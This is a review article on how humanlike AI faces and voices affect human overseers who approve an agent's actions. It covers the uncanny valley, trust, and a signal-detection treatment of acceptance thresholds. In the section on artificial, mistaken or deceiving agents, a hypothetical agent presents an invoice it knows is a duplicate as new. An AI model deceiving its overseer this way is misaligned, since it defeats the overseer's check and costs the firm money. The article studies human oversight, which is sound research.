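# Humanlike AI presentation, uncanny responses and the calibration of human oversight

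## Humanlike presentation, trust and the overseer's task

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for people in a series of steps, such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. Where mistakes would be serious, a person often has to check the agent's work, and designers decide what that person sees. They can show a plain record of the agent's actions, or give the agent a face, a voice, a name and a friendly manner.

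Suppose a clerk at a wholesale firm must approve each payment that an AI agent prepares. The clerk is the overseer, the person who checks, approves, corrects or stops the agent. In one version of the software, the clerk reads a text log with the supplier, the invoice number, the amount and a reason for paying. In another, a talking face called Maya speaks the same words in a warm voice. Both versions use the same model and make the same mistakes, including entering one invoice twice. Maya's face might make the clerk more likely to approve the duplicate invoice, unsettle the clerk enough to hold up good payments, or have no effect.

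### What designers can change

Humanlike presentation is any feature that makes a system seem human to a user. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) sorts these features into four kinds: perceptual (how the system looks), language (how it communicates), behavioural (how it acts and responds) and cognitive (the reasoning people attribute to it). *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) summarises older chatbot research, which lists more concrete features: a name, a gender, the word "I", small talk, politeness, emoticons, typing indicators and a delay before each reply. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds backstories, lasting personas and simulated empathy.

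A developer can change Maya's face, voice, name or gender without changing the agent's competence. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested different humanlike designs of a financial decision-support system in an online experiment with 1,256 people. They distinguish the design from anthropomorphism, the human traits that a person attributes to the system, because two people can find the same interface humanlike to different degrees.

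Other features are harder to isolate. An agent that explains its reasoning, or asks a question when an instruction is unclear, gives the overseer material to check. A chatty style may displace a statement such as "I could not match this invoice to an order". An overseer can reread an amount in a log but has to follow speech at the speaker's pace. An experiment that compares a talking face with a text log therefore has to keep the content and the checking time equal, or researchers may attribute to the face an effect that has another cause.

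### Mori's curve

The idea that an almost human face might put people off goes back to a short 1970 essay in a Japanese journal by Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. Mori proposed that people warm to a robot as it becomes more humanlike, until it looks nearly human. Their feeling then drops abruptly into revulsion and recovers only as the likeness becomes complete. Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, traces the English name for this drop, the uncanny valley, to a 1978 book by Jasia Reichardt.

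*The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012, authorised English translation) hypothesises that affinity plotted against human likeness forms a curve with a valley between two peaks. An industrial robot, which has neither face nor legs, lies near the origin, and a toy robot is halfway up the first hill. Near the bottom of the valley is a realistic prosthetic hand, which passes for real at first sight, but affinity turns negative when a handshake reveals its limp, cold grip. A healthy person is at the second peak. Movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. Mori's example is a robot from the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, whose smile turned creepy at half speed. The essay advises designers to aim for the moderate human likeness of the first peak rather than risk trying to reach the second.

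Mori based the curve on examples and personal impressions, not measurements, and researchers still dispute whether the valley exists. The meaning of the vertical axis is also unsettled. English writers have translated Mori's word for it, *shinwakan*, as familiarity, likableness, comfort level and affinity. In Live Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation*, Karl MacDorman, one of the translators, describes it as the feeling of being in the presence of another human being. That feeling is different from trust, and even more different from a decision to approve a payment.

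### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the belief that an agent will do what one needs under uncertainty, while reliance is the behaviour of accepting the agent's advice or letting it act. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them.

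How much people say they trust or rely on AI can differ from how much they follow its advice. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, cite a cross-cultural study whose participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements about equally after advice from either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = .425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A trust questionnaire is therefore a fairly weak guide to what the clerk will approve.

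Whether more reliance is better depends on whether the agent is right. Overreliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Calibration is the match, case by case, between how much a person relies on an agent and how reliable it is. A match on average is not enough, because a clerk who approves a random 90% of payments from an agent that is right 90% of the time catches errors only by luck.

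### Measures of appropriate reliance

Most experiments on AI advice use a judge-advisor design, in which a person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. This design yields the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, so a person can raise either score by following bad advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that appropriate reliance requires both following advice when it helps and refusing it when it does not.

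Raees and Papangelis credit Max Schemmer and colleagues with a pair of measures that does take correctness into account, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out the formulas. Both use only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. In words:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person rightly switched to correct advice ÷ all cases in which the person started out wrong and the advice was correct

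Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person rightly kept a correct answer ÷ all cases in which the person started out right and the advice was wrong

Somebody who follows all advice scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, and somebody who ignores all advice scores the reverse. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of typical scores from ten pooled datasets with more than 41,000 judgements, on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed and was right, people switched to its answer in 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. Underreliance was the larger problem in these data, since the AI was right 77% of the time.

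Calculating RAIR and RSR requires a first answer from the person, which participants gave in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Our clerk doesn't give a first answer, because the agent prepares the payment and the clerk only approves or rejects it, so the clerk's task needs a different pair of measures.

### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of decisions on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. Suppose every action leaves the overseer with an impression of how sound it is. Sound actions leave better impressions on average, but impressions are noisy, so some faulty actions look fine and some sound ones look odd. Plotted along a line, the impressions of sound and faulty actions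 form two overlapping bell curves. The overseer picks a point on the line and accepts any action whose impression lies above it.

Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the position of the chosen point relative to the midpoint between them. Let H be the share of sound actions that the overseer accepts and F the share of faulty actions that the overseer accepts. Then, if the two curves are equally wide,

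d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the overseer cannot tell sound from faulty at all. A negative c means a lenient overseer and a positive c a strict one. Berger and colleagues use the same convention for AI advice, and their pooled rates of 34% and 20% (the share of wrong advice that people took up) work out to a d′ of only about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6: poor discrimination, with a lean towards refusal.

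Here is an invented example. An agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are faulty. The same overseer checks them under three presentations.

| Presentation | Sound actions accepted | Faulty actions accepted | d′ | c | Faulty actions passed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text log | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.38 | 30 | 90 |
| Friendly face | 95% | 44% | 1.8 | −0.75 | 44 | 45 |
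| Eerie face | 80% | 17% | 1.8 | +0.06 | 17 | 180 |

With the eerie face, the overseer approves actions less readily, but d′ is unchanged. The overseer lets through 17 faulty actions instead of 30, but also blocks 90 more sound ones. The friendly face has the opposite effect. An experimenter who counted only the faulty actions caught would therefore prefer the eerie face, while one who counted only the sound actions approved would prefer the friendly one.

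Overall accuracy is a poor basis for comparing the three presentations. The overseer makes the fewest total errors with the friendly face, 89 against 120 with the log and 197 with the eerie face. With the friendly face, the overseer also accepts 899 of 1,000 actions, almost exactly the share that are sound, and so appears well calibrated on average despite accepting 44 faulty actions.

Which threshold is best depends on how common faults are and what each error costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule. The overseer should block an action when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a faulty action as from a sound one, where

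β* = (share sound ÷ share faulty) × (value of passing a sound action + cost of blocking one) ÷ (value of catching a fault + cost of missing one)

In the example, the first ratio is 9. If a missed fault is only as bad as a blocked sound action, β* is 9 and even the friendly-face overseer is too strict. Among the three presentations, the friendly face does least harm when a missed fault is less than about 3.2 times as bad as a blocked sound action. The text log does least harm between 3.2 and 6.9 times, and the eerie face does least harm above that. The lenient overseer may be the right one for a duplicate invoice that the firm can reclaim next week, but probably not for an irreversible transfer to a fraudster. On this account, overreliance means using a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means using one too strict. The same paper warns that a checking test often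 contains only a few faults, so people catch all or none of them and z becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a case to each count of hits or false alarms and one case to each total.

Interfaces move thresholds in this way, though the clearest evidence concerns how a system gives advice, not how human it looks. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some got no help, some got a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Recommendations made people more willing to say the theme was present. Compared with no help, c fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation. Neither d′ nor accuracy differed reliably between the groups. People who knew more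 about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge did not predict where they set the threshold.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how easily a summary score can hide such a shift. Explanations raised its measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they raised acceptance of correct and incorrect AI advice by amounts that did not measurably differ. When most advice is correct, a general increase in acceptance improves the score even if nobody has become better at spotting errors, and a friendly face could raise the score in the same way.

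### Artificial, mistaken or deceiving

People can detect three different things about an agent, and writers on humanlike AI do not always keep them apart.

Experimenters test whether people can tell that an agent is artificial by mixing real faces or voices with synthetic ones. The clerk already knows that Maya is software, so being good at recognising synthetic faces doesn't directly help with the payments.

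An agent's mistakes are in its output and may not show in its face. If Maya misreads an invoice number and asks for approval to pay the same bill again, the clerk has to compare the payment with the order book to catch the error.

An agent deceives its overseer when it misleads them with an account that conflicts with information it has. Suppose the agent has recorded that an invoice is a duplicate but presents it as new. The order book would still expose the payment, but a clerk who relies on the agent's account has lost that check. Everett and colleagues make a similar distinction between performance trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, and moral trust, which includes the belief that it is sincere. A system can earn performance trust without deserving moral trust. Everyday language blurs this distinction. Everett and colleagues note that chatbots have a reputation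 for "lying" because they produce false statements.

Each task has its own d′, and skill at one may not carry over to another. An uncanny response, the unease that something almost human can cause, might well help a person recognise a synthetic face. Researchers would need to test separately whether it also helps people detect a bad payment or a false report.

### Trust games and effect sizes

Many experiments on humanlike faces use questionnaires or a trust game from economics, and include no task with right and wrong outputs. In the trust game, a player receives some money and decides how much to send to a partner, who in some adaptations is an AI system. The experimenter usually multiplies the amount sent, and the partner decides how much to return. Researchers treat the amount the player sends as the measure of trusting behaviour.

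One advantage of the game is that people risk something. But Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system is unlikely to value money as humans do, which makes it an odd stand-in for a human partner. The game also has a limitation for studying oversight. Unless the experimenter varies how trustworthy the partners are, the amount sent measures how readily people trust rather than how well they choose whom to trust, so it resembles c more than d′.

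To compare results across different scales, researchers often report Hedges' g, the difference between two group means in units of the standard deviation that the groups share, with a small correction for sample size:

g = (mean 1 − mean 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation × [1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9)]

N is the total number of participants. Suppose 40 people rate Maya's trustworthiness at 4.8 out of 7 on average, 40 others rate the text log at 4.2, and the standard deviation is 1.2. The difference is half a standard deviation, and the correction reduces it from 0.500 to 0.495. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a g of 0.5 and bell-shaped ratings, the average person in the Maya group gives a higher rating than about 69% of the people in the text group. This noticeable difference in attitude could occur with any of the three rows in the table above.

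## Why humanlike machines might unsettle people or win their trust

Maya's face could make the clerk warier of the agent or more willing to go along with it, and psychologists have proposed explanations for both. The theories of unease grew out of work on robots and animated characters, and the theories of trust out of research on computers, aircraft cockpits and economic games. None of them was originally about people who check an agent's work, so applying them to the clerk takes some inference.

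### Mismatched features and doubtful categories

According to perceptual mismatch theories, a face looks eerie when some of its features look more human or more real than others, such as human skin around computer-modelled eyes or a human voice coming from a robot's head. A plainly artificial face should cause no unease if all its features are equally artificial. These theories would be wrong if faces with mismatched features looked no eerier than evenly artificial ones.

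According to category uncertainty theories, which go back to a 1906 essay by the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch, things seem eerie when people doubt whether they are a person or a doll, alive or lifeless. The faces that are hardest to sort should then be the eeriest. In *Categorization difficulty is associated with negative evaluation in the "uncanny valley" phenomenon*, Yamada, Kawabe and Ihaya (2012) blended pictures of real, stuffed and cartoon faces and linked difficulty in sorting them to negative impressions. But doubt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Diel and MacDorman (2021) point out in *Creepy cats and strange high houses* that something uncanny, such as a skeleton, can belong to a familiar category.

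A face halfway between artificial and real may have mismatched features and also be hard to classify, so experimenters have to separate the two effects. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman (2016), in *Familiar faces rendered strange*, used photographs and computer models of six people, two animals and four objects, and blended each photograph with its model in different ways. In some blends, every feature became more real at the same rate. In others, the eyes and mouth changed before or after the skin and nose, so a face could have real eyes and modelled skin. The 365 students who rated the pictures found the mixed human faces eerier than the evenly blended ones in six of ten comparisons, and the mixed animal faces eerier in seven of ten. Mixing made no reliable difference for the camera, car, washing machine or water lily. The effects were small, just under half a standard deviation at most for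 the animals.

*A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses* (Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues, 2015) found good support for the mismatch explanation, but too few results on categorisation difficulty to reach a firm conclusion. *Understanding the Uncanny* reports aversion to both atypical features and ambiguous categories, so the two causes can coexist.

### Moore's model

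*A Bayesian explanation of the 'Uncanny Valley' effect and related psychological phenomena* (Moore, 2012) combined the two ideas in a formula. In this model, people feel uneasy when they are surer about some features of a face than others, but not when they are equally unsure about all of them.

The model builds on categorical perception, the tendency to perceive things as closer to the typical member of a category than they are. Ueyama (2015) sets out the steps in *A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect* and uses the model to simulate how children with autism might respond to robots.

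1. Each feature of a face is a cue, S, somewhere on a scale from machinelike (0) to human (1). The viewer perceives it with some noise and estimates how probable each category, C, is by Bayes' rule:

   P(C | S) = P(S | C) × P(C) ÷ P(S)

2. The viewer then forms an impression of how human the feature is, E[H | S]. Likely categories pull this impression towards their own centres. The size of the pull is the displacement:

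   D(S) = E[H | S] − S

3. If the viewer's impressions of the eyes and the skin shift by the same amount, the face still looks coherent. If they shift by different amounts, the viewer feels perceptual tension, V, which is the variance of the displacements across the cues:

   V = E[D²] − (E[D])²

4. Affinity, F, is familiarity minus tension:

   F(S) = P(S) − k × V

   Here P(S) is how often such a stimulus occurs, and k is the viewer's sensitivity to conflicting cues.

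Ueyama's settings allow a worked example. The human category is narrow and centred on 1, a broad background category is centred on 0.5, and k is 150. The face has two cues at the same point on the scale, but the viewer perceives one of them, say the skin, with four times as much noise as the other, say the eyes. Averaging over the two cues gives these values:

| Position on the scale | Familiarity, P(S) | Weighted tension, k × V | Affinity, F |
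|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 1.0 | 2.14 | 0.01 | 2.13 |

(P(S) is a probability density, so it can exceed 1.)

At 0.7, the skin has a 49% chance of being human, and the viewer perceives it as 0.83. The eyes are almost certainly not human, and the viewer still perceives them as 0.70. This mismatch between the two cues produces the valley. At 1.0, both cues are probably human and the tension almost vanishes.

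The depth of the valley depends heavily on k. With k at 50 instead of 150, affinity at 0.7 is a mild 0.32. A modeller who chooses k freely can draw a deep valley or almost none, so the formula makes a risky prediction only if somebody measures sensitivity separately.

Moore's version also failed a test, because it predicts that conflicting cues cause unease in any kind of thing, and Chattopadhyay and MacDorman found this only for people and animals. They replaced P(S) with ratings of how familiar each picture looked, citing perceptual narrowing. As infants grow up, they become expert in the faces around them, so a small flaw in a face looks stranger than an equal flaw in a washing machine. The revised curve's shape matched the eeriness ratings closely for human faces, less well for animals and least well for objects.

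That match is weaker evidence than it looks. The revised formula uses the participants' own familiarity ratings, on scales such as "rarely seen" to "common", and Chattopadhyay and MacDorman compared its output with ratings from "ordinary" to "creepy". Scales this similar are almost guaranteed to agree to some extent.

### Machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, tried to explain the unease by the kind of mind people attribute to a machine. They distinguish agency, the capacity to plan, act and control oneself, from experience, the capacity to feel and sense. People grant machines some agency but very little experience. *The eyes are the window to the uncanny valley* summarizes this account as "robots are creepy when they seem to feel".

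*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) summarises the experiments behind this idea. People found a robot more unnerving when they could see its humanlike face than when they saw only its mechanical parts. Perceived experience statistically accounted for the difference, but perceived agency did not. People also found a computer more unnerving when Gray and Wegner described it as able to feel hunger and fear than when they described it as able only to plan and act, though it looked the same in both cases. If the theory is right, Maya would be safer saying "I checked this invoice" than "I'm worried about this invoice".

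The theory also implies that the machines that seem to feel most should be the eeriest. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, found otherwise using robot pictures that ranged from very machinelike to very human. People credited the most humanlike robots with the most experience, yet those pictures were furthest from the uncanny valley. A defender could reply that these robots no longer looked like machines, so seeing feelings in them did not violate people's expectations of machines. Another problem for the theory is that, in a meta-analysis cited by Jang and colleagues, appearance often affected eeriness more than ascribed feelings did. Written descriptions of a robot's feelings had a negligible effect once people could also see the robot.

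### Broken expectations

According to a broader theory, people are unsettled when a thing looks as if it will behave one way and then behaves another. A machine that seems to feel is one example, and so is Mori's prosthetic hand, which passes for real until somebody shakes it. *Robots with Display Screens* cites a study in which people who had expected a healthcare robot to be humanlike had higher blood pressure while interacting with it. On this theory, a very humanlike agent should cause no unease if it behaves the way it looks, and a machinelike agent could cause unease by acting too human.

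Jang and colleagues gave 193 students a short scripted session with an AI counsellor that looked either like a machine or like a person. The counsellor said nothing about itself, mentioned mild experiences of its own or confided deep feelings. Ratings of closeness to the machinelike counsellor rose from 3.25 with no disclosure to 4.21 with mild disclosure, then fell to 3.45 with deep disclosure. Ratings for the humanlike counsellor rose at each step, from 2.90 to 3.35 to 4.11. The students rated closeness, trust and similar qualities but not eeriness, so the drop for the machinelike counsellor may have been a loss of warmth without any uncanny response.

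Expectations about behaviour cannot explain every case. *A stimulus exposure of 50 ms elicits the uncanny valley effect* reports the effect at an exposure too brief for a face to behave unexpectedly. A viewer might still have expectations about how a face should look, but a theory that includes these is hard to distinguish from perceptual mismatch. It is also hard to refute, because researchers can describe almost any bad reaction as a broken expectation unless they measure the expectation beforehand.

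### Disease and death

According to evolutionary theories, the uncanny response is a false alarm. A body that looks human but slightly wrong might be diseased, and germs spread most easily between closely related organisms, so our ancestors would have benefited from keeping away. In another version, a lifeless human figure reminds people of death. Mori mentioned corpses when he speculated that the uncanny valley protects people from danger. Kätsyri and colleagues object that corpses are poor evidence for a valley because they horrify people for reasons other than being almost human.

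If disease avoidance explains uncanny responses, a distorted house should not be eerie, because lifeless objects carry no infection. Diel and MacDorman tested this prediction along with those of eight other groups of theories. Their 136 participants rated 50 pictures, some of which used the Thatcher illusion, in which inverting the eyes and mouth of an upright face makes it look grotesque. On a scale from 0 to 100, this raised eeriness by 49 points for human faces and 31 for cats. Inverting the doors and windows of houses raised it by 13. Disease avoidance can explain why people reacted most to the human faces, but not why they reacted to the houses at all.

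Theories based on avoiding disease and other threats predicted seven of the experiment's nine effects, perceptual mismatch predicted six, and the basic form of category uncertainty predicted three. Configural processing predicted eight. According to this theory, people recognise familiar things by the spatial relations between their parts and react when those relations are wrong. It explains the ranking by how much practice people have had, since they see more human faces than cat faces and houses vary more in layout. The scores are only a rough guide because they depend on which effects the researchers chose to test and how they interpreted each theory. The faces in the experiment were badly distorted or disfigured, whereas Maya's would probably have subtler flaws.

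A test that combined unusual faces with sick, dead or dangerous ones could not show which mechanism operates when people use an ordinary work interface. Mismatch and configural processing are the more useful theories for designers because they concern features designers can change, such as the eyes or the timing of the lips.

### Social rules, credibility shortcuts and the need for company

The best-known theory of why people might trust humanlike machines is that computers are social actors. Clifford Nass and colleagues argued in the 1990s that people apply social rules to computers out of habit, even when they know a computer isn't a person. In one of their experiments, people who had worked with a computer were in effect polite to it, rating its performance more favorably when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. A clerk who responds to Maya in this way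 might hesitate to reject a payment that Maya has politely explained. It would count against the theory if names, voices and good manners made no difference to how people treated an agent.

Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher, proposed in 2008 that features of an interface trigger mental shortcuts people use to judge credibility. A face or a chatty reply may suggest that somebody is present and attentive, while a plainly automatic display may suggest that the information is impartial, a shortcut Sundar calls the machine heuristic. Maya and the text log could therefore both gain the clerk's trust, for different reasons. The theory can't predict which would gain more unless a researcher knows which shortcut the clerk will use.

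Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo asked in 2007 when people attribute human traits to things at all. Their theory has three parts:

- People reach for what they know about humans when a thing resembles one and they know little else about it.
- They anthropomorphise more when they need to understand or predict something.
- They do so more when they lack company.

A clerk should therefore see Maya as more like a person if the clerk is lonely or Maya behaves unpredictably. An experiment could refute this by varying loneliness or predictability and finding no change in anthropomorphism.

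This is a theory of anthropomorphism, so applying it to trust requires a link between the two. Jang and colleagues found such a link in their counselling experiment. Students who saw the counsellor as more humanlike trusted it more, by 0.71 of a point for each point of anthropomorphism, after the researchers adjusted for the students' prior views and the counsellor's level of disclosure. But the students gave both ratings after the same conversation, so a pleasant session could have raised both. The researchers varied what the counsellor said and how it looked, but they only measured anthropomorphism and did not vary it directly.

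### Deference to machines and fear of betrayal

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists studying it in aircraft cockpits distinguished errors of commission, such as following a wrong instruction from the system, from errors of omission, such as missing a problem because no alarm sounded. One reason for the bias is the belief that machines are objective. If that belief matters most, the clerk should defer more to the bare log than to Maya, the opposite of what one would expect if the clerk followed social rules. A fair test would give people the same faulty outputs under both presentations and compare which ones they let through.

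Both ideas could be true at different times. People may trust a machinelike agent more than a humanlike one at first, but lose that trust faster after it makes a mistake. Jang and colleagues cite research in which humanlike agents kept people's trust better after making errors. This could help or hurt oversight, because lower trust is sometimes the right response to an error.

Betrayal aversion is the extra reluctance people feel when a loss would come from somebody's choice rather than from bad luck. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* applies it to AI. If a plain text log leads a clerk to approve a bad payment, the clerk may blame the software or its designer. If a humanlike agent called Maya does, the clerk may feel that Maya betrayed them. Names, voices and faces make an agent seem to have more of a will of its own, so the prospect of betrayal should make people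 more reluctant to trust it. The same features can also make the agent seem capable and kind, and the article accepts that trust could rise or fall overall. Since either result would fit this account, only a narrower prediction could clearly fail: when two agents seem equally competent and kind, people should have less trust in the one that seems to have more of a will of its own.

Oudah and colleagues found a contrasting result when people played trust games with bots. In one experiment with 150 people, they kept the bot's picture the same and varied a written description of its abilities. People entrusted more money to bots described as able to plan and exercise self-control than to bots described as lacking these abilities. Whether the bot was described as able to feel pain made no such difference. The researchers suggest that people trust a partner only if they think it can return the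 favour.

This counts against the simplest form of betrayal aversion, in which people always trust a machine less the more it seems to have a will. It does not refute the narrower prediction, because a bot that can plan also sounds more competent, which could also raise trust.

### Predictions for the overseer

The table compares a humanlike agent with a plain one, except where noted. The theories of unease are about feelings, so their entries for the threshold depend on the added assumption that unease also affects decisions.

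| Theory | Liking | Acceptance threshold | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mismatch, including Moore's model | Lower if features differ in realism | Stricter, if unease spills over | No prediction |
| Category uncertainty | Lower if the agent is hard to classify | Stricter, if unease spills over | No prediction |
| Mind perception | Lower if the agent seems to feel | Stricter, if unease spills over; more lenient if the agent seems able to plan | No prediction |
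| Violated expectations | Lower if looks and conduct clash | Stricter, if unease spills over | No prediction |
| Avoidance of disease or death | Lower if the agent looks sick or lifeless | Stricter, if unease spills over | No prediction |
| Social rules | Higher if the agent is polite | More lenient | No prediction |
| Credibility shortcuts | Depends on the cue | More lenient for whichever agent seems more credible | Lower, if the shortcut replaces checking |
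| Needs and knowledge behind anthropomorphism | No direct prediction | More lenient, if anthropomorphism raises trust | No prediction |
| Automation bias | No prediction | More lenient for the machinelike agent | Lower for the machinelike agent, if people check it less |
| Betrayal aversion | No direct prediction | Stricter if the agent seems to have a will of its own | No prediction |

Only automation bias and credibility shortcuts clearly imply a change in discrimination (d′), and both do so through the effort people put into checking. A clerk who stops opening the order book has less evidence for telling a duplicate invoice from a new one, so d′ falls. An eerie Maya could raise d′ if unease made the clerk start checking the order book again, or lower it if the clerk kept staring at her mouth. None of the theories of unease predicts which would happen.

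The gap exists because the agent's mistakes are in its output and don't necessarily show in Maya's face. Her face or voice could help the clerk spot a bad payment only if it varied with the quality of the agent's work.

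## Rating experiments: whether the uncanny valley exists

The theories of unease assume that people recoil from things that look almost human. To test this, researchers usually show people pictures or clips of robots, dolls, computer-modelled characters and real people. Participants rate how humanlike, likeable or eerie each figure is, and the researchers plot one set of ratings against another. Researchers have now run a great many of these experiments, but many could not have shown a valley even if there was one.

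### What would count as a valley

Suppose researchers made five versions of Maya and asked people to rate how much they liked each one from 1 to 7. The invented numbers below show two results they might get.

| Version of Maya | Liking, if there is only a slope | Liking, if there is a valley |
|---|---|---|
| Robot icon | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Flat cartoon | 2.75 | 4.5 |
| Stylised 3D character | 3.5 | 5.0 |
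| Almost photographic face | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Video of a real person | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A researcher who tested only the last two versions would find that people like the real person two points more than the almost photographic face, whether or not there is a valley. To find a valley, the researcher also has to compare the almost photographic face with the stylised character. From the stylised character to the almost photographic face, liking rises by half a point if it simply increases with likeness, and falls by a full point if there is a valley.

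Lay, Brace and colleagues (2016), in *Circling Around the Uncanny Valley*, describe a circular argument that is easy to fall into. Researchers choose an android because it looks eerie, participants agree that it looks eerie, and the researchers count this as evidence for the valley. Lay and colleagues propose five principles to avoid the problem:

- The figures run from clearly artificial to fully human, with at least five points along the way.
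- Researchers establish how humanlike each figure is independently of the other ratings, or transform one figure into another in measured steps.
- Participants rate an emotional response, such as warmth or familiarity.
- Participants also rate eeriness, because people can dislike a figure without finding it eerie.
- Researchers test whether the responses depart from a straight line.

Of the 33 studies that Lay and colleagues reviewed, 7 met all five principles. These seven found an uncanny valley effect, but in several of them the eeriest figures were halfway along the scale, whereas Mori drew the valley close to the human end.

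Kätsyri and colleagues asked in their 2015 review what else might lower the ratings of almost human figures. Their main concern was morphing, in which software blends two pictures in steps, for example from a cartoon face to a photograph. Blending can leave blur and ghostly double outlines, which are worst in the middle of the series, where a researcher may expect eeriness. The reviewers therefore set aside the blended faces of Yamada and colleagues. Two participants in that experiment had said, unprompted, that they judged the pictures partly by the visual noise. The reviewers also discounted results that depended on zombies or sick-looking characters, in line with their objection to corpses.

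One of the first apparent valleys had a related problem. Karl MacDorman and Hiroshi Ishiguro showed people a series of blended photographs running from a humanoid robot to an android (a robot built to look like a person) and then to a human. Familiarity dipped and eeriness rose between the robot and the android. But as *Is it the real deal?* recounts, critics objected that the series joined several separate scales end to end. A dip at or near a join may be due more to the particular pictures on either side than to their degree of human likeness.

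Only 17 articles met Kätsyri and colleagues' selection criteria. Nine studies tested whether people respond more warmly to more humanlike figures, and seven found that they do. Only one of the eight studies that tested for a valley just short of full human likeness found one. In that study, pictures of fairly realistic prosthetic hands seemed eerier than pictures of mechanical or human hands. Results were much more consistent when researchers tested particular flaws. All four studies of figures whose features differed in realism found the expected unease, as did three of four studies of humanlike faces with odd features, such as enlarged eyes.

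Counting significant results this way is crude, because a small experiment can easily miss a real dip. Still, the lack of a significant dip in seven out of eight results is hard to reconcile with the idea that making a figure more humanlike always leads through a valley.

### Sixty robots and people

Strait and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Uncanny*, ran one of the more careful tests. They had 30 people judge 120 photographs for how humanlike and how unusual each figure was, and whether it was a robot or a person. They then chose 60 of the photographs, ten of each of six kinds of figure. Every figure had a neutral expression, and its face and upper body were visible.

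Another 72 people then saw each photograph for up to 12 seconds. They could press the space bar to remove it, but the screen stayed blank for the rest of the 12 seconds, so pressing did not let them finish sooner. Afterwards they explained why they had or had not pressed, and rated the figure's eeriness.

| Kind of figure | Average eeriness | Viewings ended early |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly mechanical robots | 2.50 | 30% |
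| Androids that are easy to mistake for people | 3.57 | 32% |
| Robots with a mechanical body and a humanlike head | 6.09 | 46% |
| People with bionic limbs | 4.50 | 27% |
| People in black contact lenses that cover the whole eye | 6.05 | 48% |
| Ordinary people | 1.26 | 37% |

Strait and colleagues combined the four middle groups into a class of highly humanlike figures. Participants rated this class as more humanlike than the mechanical robots and less humanlike than ordinary people, so it lies where the valley should be. Its average eeriness was 5.05, well above the averages for mechanical robots and ordinary people. Half of the figures in this class were real people, although the hypothesis is about robots. But the 20 humanlike robots alone averaged 4.83, so the result doesn't depend on including real people.

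The button presses are harder to interpret because they don't show why participants ended a viewing. Participants ended 38% of their viewings of highly humanlike figures early and 37% of their viewings of ordinary people, which was not a significant difference. Their reasons differed, though. Among the 39 participants in this part of the analysis, unease accounted for 48% of the early endings for highly humanlike figures and only 3% of those for ordinary people, most of which were due to boredom. Similarly, a clerk who keeps looking away from Maya might be unnerved or just bored.

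The androids, which come closest to what Mori had in mind, were not especially eerie. Participants rated them about one point above the mechanical robots and ended viewings of both about equally often. The eeriest robots had a humanlike head on a visibly mechanical body. Among robots, inconsistent features seem to have mattered more than how human they looked.

Among the photographs of people, Strait and colleagues found the strongest aversion to those showing black contact lenses. The researchers had chosen the lenses to make the wearer's category ambiguous, but participants miscategorized these people only 14% of the time, compared with 26% for the androids, and rated them far more unusual than the people with bionic limbs. Television dramas also use such lenses to mark a character as not human. The aversion may therefore reflect strange eyes, a learned association or doubt about what the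 figure was, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

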